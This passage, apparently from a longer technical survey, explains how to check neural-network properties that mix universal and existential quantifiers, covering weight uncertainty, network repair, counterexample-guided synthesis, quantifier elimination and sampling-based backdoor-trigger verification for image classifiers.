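A property can also quantify over the network's weights. Memory faults can change them, analogue chips store them imprecisely, and someone may want to know whether any such error could lead to an unsafe output:

```
exists w . exists x .  w within tolerance, x permitted, output unsafe
```

This prefix has a single block, but the membership lemma doesn't apply. Suppose the first ReLU in the edge detector has an uncertain output weight w. The score then contains w × (x1 - x2), a product of two unknowns, which linear real arithmetic cannot express. In deeper networks, a chain of d uncertain weights produces a term of degree d. An uncertain threshold in place of 0.5 would not cause this problem, because the network only adds it.

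Wurm proves that this problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems reducible to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, but nobody knows whether it lies within the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is ∃ℝ-hard even for networks without ReLUs, for which the standard verification questions are linear programs when the weights are fixed. It also remains ∃ℝ-complete if the tolerances shrink as a power of the network's size.

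In the proof, the network's only input is 1, so multiplying it by an uncertain weight gives a neuron whose value is that weight. The network then multiplies this value by a second uncertain weight, and the property requires the result to be 1. Such products, together with sums, can encode any problem in ∃ℝ. The construction uses some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. It is not known whether the result holds when each weight occurs only once, and the case of a single faulty weight is also open.

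Some tools encode a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program. Treating the weights as variables makes the constraints nonlinear, and the problem then has no polynomial-size reformulation as a mixed-integer linear program unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

Repairing a network combines both difficulties, because one must decide whether new weights exist that make every permitted image safe. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ2. If they can be any real numbers in a range, Wurm places it one level above ∃ℝ in a corresponding hierarchy for polynomial arithmetic.

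### What worst-case results leave open

Robustness is already co-NP-complete, yet α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the regular instances in the 2026 competition. Better engineering also helps without changing the complexity class. Henzinger and colleagues improved their solver encoding of a 6-bit MNIST classifier in three ways, which raised the number of images solved at their largest perturbation from 1 to 54 out of 97. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why tools accept properties with only universal quantifiers and reject those that mix universal and existential ones. A Σ2-complete problem may also have many easy instances, and the edge detector's mixed properties took only a few lines to settle by hand.

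Difficult networks are not necessarily rare. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian, who adds random noise to every weight before asking an ordinary robustness question. No exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on such networks unless randomised programs can solve every NP problem efficiently. Wurm also cites Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors, who showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. That result concerns particular networks that an attacker builds, so it neither implies the Σ2 theorem nor follows from it.

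An NP-hard problem does not by definition take exponential time, though people often read the term that way. That reading relied on a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Computational Complexity*) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture in October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time. For a million variables, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 270,000, so the running time is still far too long to be practical.

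The refutation also removes the support for an exponential lower bound on exact neural network verification. Wurm's clause-counting network has 4n + 2m + 1 neurons for n variables and m clauses, so the hypothesis implied that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The new algorithm doesn't provide a faster verifier, because translating a network into 3SAT can produce many more variables than the network has neurons. Whether P equals NP remains open, and the completeness results in this section still stand because none of them relied on the hypothesis.

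## Checking a property that mixes forall and exists

Daggitt and colleagues attribute the ban on alternating quantifiers to current solver technology. The ban applies only to single queries. If a tool rejects a property, the user can often still settle it by combining several permitted queries or by checking a slightly different property. These methods differ in how much work they require from the user and in what their results prove.

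### Writing out the finite quantifier

If one quantifier ranges over a list, the user can replace it with one case per entry. Depending on the order of the quantifiers, the cases become either separate queries or network copies within one query. For a list of n entries:

| Property | What the list contains | What to run | The property is true if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forall x . exists d | Images | n queries, one per image | All are sat |
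| exists d . forall x | Images | One query with n copies | It is sat |
| forall x . exists d | Perturbations | One negated query with n copies | It is unsat |
| exists d . forall x | Perturbations | n negated queries, one per perturbation | At least one is unsat |

These counts assume that the condition concerns only the perturbed image. If the original image varies and the condition also depends on its label, each query needs one more copy.

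The expanded property is equivalent to the original, so the method's only drawback is the time it takes. That time can be prohibitive, as with the 256^9 queries for a 3 by 3 trigger in an 8-bit image. Separate queries can at least run in parallel. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that most verifiers check similar images one by one, and proposes verifying them in groups to save time.

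Multiple copies of a network within one query are harder to handle. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, note that an exact encoding of k copies can need k binary variables for every ReLU, and that solving time grows exponentially with their number. With one copy for each of 50 images, a network with 1,000 ReLUs can need up to 50,000 variables.

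A short list can also stand in for a continuum. Take the earlier claim that every image has a perturbation of at most 0.25 per pixel that makes it "flat", and let perturbed pixels leave [0, 1]. Two perturbations are enough to prove it, (-0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, -0.25). The query asks for an image on which both fail:

```
0 <= x1 <= 1  and  0 <= x2 <= 1
s(x1 - 0.25, x2 + 0.25) > 0
s(x1 + 0.25, x2 - 0.25) > 0
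```

On valid images, the second line requires x1 < x2 and the third requires x1 > x2, so the query is unsat and the claim is true. A sat answer would have meant only that these two perturbations don't cover every image, and the user could have added another.

For ordinary programs, *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) instead lists executions for the outer forall, so the SMT solver doesn't have to handle the alternation. This works for finding bugs, because one execution without a match refutes the property, but a partial list of executions cannot prove it.

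### One perturbation for fifty images

RABBit, a verifier by Suresh and colleagues, checks universal perturbations over a list of images. It computes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly when the most damaging single perturbation is applied to all of them. Checking each image separately also gives a lower bound, but a pessimistic one, because it counts every image that has a harmful perturbation as misclassified, even if that perturbation differs from image to image.

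The edge detector shows the difference. At epsilon = 0.3, some perturbation fools (0.9, 0.1) and another fools its mirror image (0.1, 0.9), so separate checks guarantee an accuracy of 0%. Linear lower bounds on the two scores give a better result:

```
s(0.9 + d1, 0.1 + d2)  >=  0.3 + d1 - d2
s(0.1 + d1, 0.9 + d2)  >=  0.3 - d1 + d2
average of the two     >=  0.3
```

The average is positive for every d, so at least one image remains an "edge" and the accuracy is at least 50%. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* introduced this kind of joint bound. In general the perturbation terms don't cancel completely, which lowers the bound by epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the remaining coefficients. The verifier therefore uses gradient steps to search for a weighted average and ReLU slopes that make the bound as high as possible.

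RABBit adds branch and bound to this approach. In one mode it splits ReLUs across all the copies at once, and in another it splits each copy separately, which explores more cases per image. It then feeds both sets of results into a small mixed-integer program.

Suresh and colleagues tested nine networks, each on ten random sets of 50 images, with 50 minutes per set. For a CIFAR-10 network at epsilon = 5/255, RABBit proved an average worst-case accuracy of at least 59.8%, compared with 55.0% for the best earlier tool. Its gains across the nine networks ranged from 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points. Any bound above 0% shows that no single perturbation fools all 50 images, so the bound is more informative than the yes-or-no property. Because RABBit is incomplete, the true worst-case accuracy may be higher than the bound.

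Fukuda and colleagues describe RABBit as early work on branch and bound for properties that relate several runs of a network. They criticise it for splitting individual neurons instead of the differences between copies of the network. However, their tool addresses global robustness, so the two tools' results aren't directly comparable.

### Supplying the witness as a function

In "forall x . exists d", the perturbation may depend on the image. If the user can supply a function w that returns a suitable perturbation for each image, only the forall remains:

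```
forall x . exists d . P(x, d)
forall x . P(x, w(x))
```

The second line implies the first. Logicians call w a Skolem function.

At epsilon = 0.3, every image can be fooled if perturbed pixels may leave [0, 1]. The earlier argument for this already contains a witness function: push the pixels 0.6 further apart if the image is "flat", and 0.5 closer together if it is an "edge". The direction depends on which pixel is brighter, so w has four regions. Each region gets one query, which asks for an image on which w fails:

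| Region | w(x) | Condition for failure | Why no image meets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, x1 >= x2 | (0.3, -0.3) | s(x + w(x)) <= 0 | The new difference is at least 0.6 |
| Flat, x1 < x2 | (-0.3, 0.3) | s(x + w(x)) <= 0 | The new difference is above 0.6 in size |
| Edge, x1 > x2 | (-0.25, 0.25) | s(x + w(x)) > 0 | The new difference is at most 0.5 |
| Edge, x1 < x2 | (0.25, -0.25) | s(x + w(x)) > 0 | The new difference is at most 0.5 in size |

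Each of the four queries uses two copies of the network, one for the original label and one for the perturbed image, and all four are unsat. Since w never changes a pixel by more than 0.3 and the regions cover the whole pixel box, the property holds. The user also has to check that the regions cover the box, because a forgotten region produces no query and so no warning.

A sat answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the perturbed pixels must stay in [0, 1] and the user keeps the same w. Now w fails on (0.5, 0.1), which it moves to the invalid image (0.8, -0.2), and also on (0, 0). To find out whether w or the property is at fault, the user can hold the image fixed and run an ordinary exists query over d. For (0.5, 0.1) the query is sat, because d = (0.3, 0) produces the edge (0.8, 0.1), so w needs improving. For (0, 0) the query is unsat, which refutes the property.

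If a forall-exists property of a ReLU network is true and uses only linear constraints, it has a witness function w that is linear on each of finitely many regions, but there may be far too many regions to write down. For a real classifier, a more practical choice of w is a second network, trained to produce adversarial perturbations and joined to the first. The verifier then checks a property of the combined network that uses only forall.

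Control engineers work this way routinely. To show that a system settles at a target state, they look for a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and which falls at every step. "From every state, some control input makes V fall" is a forall followed by an exists. Once a controller π chooses the input, the property becomes:

```
forall x .  x is not the target  =>  V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)
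```

Here f gives the next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to pass such a condition to α,β-CROWN as a single computation that contains the controller, the system and V. The verifier then runs branch and bound on a box of states, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. V barely changes near the target, so the check allows a small tolerance.

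Researchers in software verification have reached a similar compromise. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) describes methods that replace the existential quantifier with a strategy that constructs the second run of a system while the first unfolds. This takes less computation than a complete method but may fail to prove a true property. Complete methods have to complement the system once per quantifier alternation, which the paper describes as infeasible in practice. *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (2025) makes the same reduction, as its title states, and describes Hypra, a tool whose users annotate a program with hints for the existential witnesses. A user verifying an image classifier has to provide equivalent hints.

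### Proposing and verifying in turn

For "exists d . forall x", the witness is a single value of d that works for every x. The user can guess a value and check it with an ordinary forall query. If the guess fails, the counterexample narrows down the next guess. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

Take the edge detector's trigger question again: is there a value t of the first pixel that makes every image "flat"?

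```
exists t . forall x2 .  s(t, x2) <= 0
```

Each counterexample adds the constraint that the next t must make that image "flat" too:

| Round | Proposed t | Counterexample | New constraint | Values of t that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 1 | s(t, 1) <= 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | x2 = 0 | s(t, 0) <= 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | None | | |

In the third round the verifier proves that t = 0.5 is a trigger.

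No 8-bit brightness level equals 0.5, so for image files no candidate is left after two rounds and the answer is no. The loop needed two verification queries instead of one for each of the 256 levels.

A candidate that passes verification is a witness, which proves the property. If no candidate satisfies the condition at all the recorded counterexamples, none can satisfy the full forall, which includes them, so the property is false. The proposal step is itself an exists query with one network copy per counterexample, so it slows down as the list grows.

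With a finite set of candidates, the loop always ends, because every round eliminates at least the value just tried. But the complexity of trigger detection suggests that some networks need more than polynomially many rounds. With real-valued candidates, the loop may never end. Suppose the proposer always tries the smallest remaining t, and the verifier returns a counterexample halfway between t + 0.5 and 1. The proposals are then 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, which approach 0.5 without reaching it. Asking the verifier for the worst counterexample instead of any counterexample fixes this case, but not every case.

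In control, the proposer is often a neural network in training. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes loops in which a learner fits a candidate Lyapunov function to sampled states and a solver searches for a state that violates the conditions. The paper calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but reports that the approach works on a wide range of problems. The algorithm in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) adds each counterexample to the training data until the verifier finds no more. If the learner cannot produce a candidate, the algorithm restarts with a finer model of the system.

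With a trained proposer, a candidate that passes verification is still a witness, but the loop can no longer prove that no witness exists, because training can fail even when there is one. Wurm places backdoor scanners such as Neural Cleanse in the same family, describing them as heuristic searches over triggers that use a test resembling verification. Restricting the candidates to stored brightness levels avoids false alarms from grey triggers.

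### Repairing a network with the same loop

Repair is possible if there exist new weights that make a property hold for all permitted images. In the earlier training example, the edge detector's threshold was an adjustable number b, and (0.9, 0.1) had to stay an "edge" at epsilon = 0.2. When the loop tries b = 0.5, the verifier finds a counterexample, which adds the constraint b < 0.4. The loop then proposes b = 0.39, and the verifier proves the property for that value.

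The proposal step is easy here because b enters the score linearly. The same is true of any repair that changes only the last layer, since the earlier layers produce constants for each recorded counterexample. Changing several layers brings back the products of unknown weights, but this doesn't affect verification because each candidate network has fixed weights.

A repair can also break something that used to work. With b = 0.39, images with a difference between 0.39 and 0.5 change from "flat" to "edge". The user has to specify every property that the repair should preserve, and the verifier has to check all of them in each round. Wurm considers counterexample-guided learning during training a reasonable response to the difficulty of checking monotonicity in arbitrary networks.

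### Eliminating a quantifier

Quantifier elimination replaces a quantified formula with an equivalent one that no longer mentions the variable. For linear constraints, one method is the Fourier-Motzkin elimination that Vehicle's compiler uses. On the trigger question, it removes x2:

```
some x2 gives "edge"   0 <= x2 <= 1  and  (x2 > t + 0.5  or  x2 < t - 0.5)
remove x2              t + 0.5 < 1   or   t - 0.5 > 0
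simplify               t < 0.5       or   t > 0.5
negate                 t = 0.5
```

The last line describes all the triggers at once, whereas CEGIS stops at the first one it finds. The method is just as informative when a property is false. For example, "every image can be fooled" is false at epsilon = 0.3 when perturbed pixels are confined to [0, 1]. Eliminating the perturbation shows that the images that can't be fooled are exactly those with both pixels at most 0.2 or both at least 0.8.

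The formulas grow quickly. If 20 inequalities contain ten lower and ten upper bounds on a variable, pairing them can leave 100 inequalities. With the same even split each time, eliminating the next three variables raises the number to 2,500, then about 1.6 million, then about 600 billion. Many of these are redundant, but finding the redundant ones also takes work. ReLUs multiply the work further, because each combination of their cases needs its own elimination. Alternating quantifiers makes this worse because eliminating an exists produces an "or" of cases. Negating it for the next block gives an "and" of alternatives, which the method may have to multiply out again.

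Quantifier elimination is exact, so it fails only if it runs out of time or memory. Bollig, who uses automata to decide the same logic, says that his lecture notes do not aim for optimal algorithms and that practical methods have to scale to networks with millions of parameters.

A solver for quantified arithmetic can take the mixed formula directly. According to *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution*, Yices 2.2 added a dedicated algorithm for exists-forall queries to help users choose the parameters of a system. Such an algorithm can also check a forall-exists property, because the property's negation is an exists-forall formula. Like other uses of SMT solvers, this approach is realistic only for small networks.

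### Replacing a quantifier with samples

Sampling weakens "all images" to "nearly all images from some distribution". To test whether every image can be fooled, a user can draw n images at random from that distribution and search for a perturbation that fools the network on each. If every search succeeds, then with 95% confidence the share of images that can't be fooled is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

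For the edge detector at epsilon = 0.3 with the pixel limit, the resistant images form two squares in opposite corners of the pixel box, covering 8% of its area. Ten random images would all miss both squares about 43% of the time, and it takes 36 images to bring that chance below 5%.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) describes a more elaborate method for proving that no 3 by 3 patch, kept at one position, makes the network give a chosen label to at least a certain share of images. If a patch works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set with a probability of at least 0.9^5, or 59%. So at most 41% of such sets can have no single patch that works on all five. The procedure draws sets one at a time, tries to prove that each has no such patch, and stops when the share of successful proofs is convincingly above 41%.

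To check one set of sampled images, the program tries every position of the patch. A 3 by 3 patch has 676 possible positions in a 28 by 28 image. At each position, the program leaves the nine patch pixels free and computes linear bounds for each image, which give constraints that any successful trigger must meet. If the constraints from the images contradict one another, no single trigger at that position works for all of them. The method enumerates the positions and the sampled images, and over-approximates the effect of the continuous pixel values.

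In their main example, Pham and Sun set the test's error rates to 1%. For one target label, the test stopped after 95 sets, the minimum with those settings, so the program must have proved every set free of a common trigger. Another label required 188 sets. For weaker triggers, such as patches that work on 80% of images, the threshold rises from 41% to 67% and the minimum from 95 to 155 sets.

Their first experiment, which used no statistics, covered 51 MNIST networks with ten target labels each. In 455 of the 510 cases, the program proved that no single trigger works on all of the first 100 test images. Such a proof doesn't exclude a trigger that works on 99 of them. The statistical version addresses such triggers, but it took about half an hour per label for a network with 30 hidden neurons and nearly six hours for one with 250.

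They also planted backdoors in 45 networks. The attack worked in 33, and the program recovered the trigger in all of those. In one network trained on clean data, the program found patches for two labels that worked on at least 80% of images, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it.

All these results depend on the image population, here the 10,000 MNIST test images, and on the assumed patch size. The test can also be inconclusive when the bounds are too loose. The number of images per set is a compromise, because the network is easy to fool on all the images in a small set at once, while a large set takes longer to check and requires more rounds.

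*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) samples images from a generator and, for each one, samples perturbations to estimate how likely a random perturbation is to violate robustness. It then reports how this risk varies over the images. A low risk is useful evidence of robustness to random noise, but much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker, who needs only one harmful perturbation and will search for it.

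### Proving a simpler property instead

Checking a property with only one quantifier block can sometimes settle a property that mixes forall and exists. If the simpler property is stronger and holds, the mixed one also holds, and if it is weaker and fails, the mixed one also fails. If a stronger property fails or a weaker one holds, the mixed property could still be true or false.

The claim that no single perturbation fools every image is a mixed property because it says that for every perturbation there exists an image that keeps its label. One way to prove it is to prove the stronger property that one particular image is robust, which takes an ordinary robustness query. At epsilon = 0.3 with the pixel limit, the black image (0, 0) keeps its label under every valid perturbation, so the claim is true. Without the limit, the claim is still true, but this approach fails because every image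 has some perturbation that fools it. The claim can still be proved using two images together, as shown earlier with the average of the scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

Choosing the simpler property takes some insight into the network. Suppose the second pixel is a secret that is either 0 or 1, and the user wants every score that occurs with one value to occur with the other as well. A natural one-block version is non-interference, which compares images with the same first pixel:

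```
forall x1 .  s(x1, 0) = s(x1, 1)
```

This is false, as the earlier counterexample showed. The original property is nevertheless true, and a better pairing proves it:

```
forall x1 .  s(x1, 0) = s(1 - x1, 1)
```

Both sides equal x1 - 0.5. The failure of the first version was a fact about the pairing, not about what the scores reveal.

For surjectivity, the earlier continuity argument for under-approximations can replace the inner quantifier. The images (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have the lowest and highest scores, so by continuity every score in between occurs on the line that joins them. Two evaluations of the network are therefore enough to decide a property that Vehicle's compiler rejects. The argument works because the network outputs only one score. With two scores, the outputs along the line form a curve in the plane, which can miss almost every point other than its endpoints.
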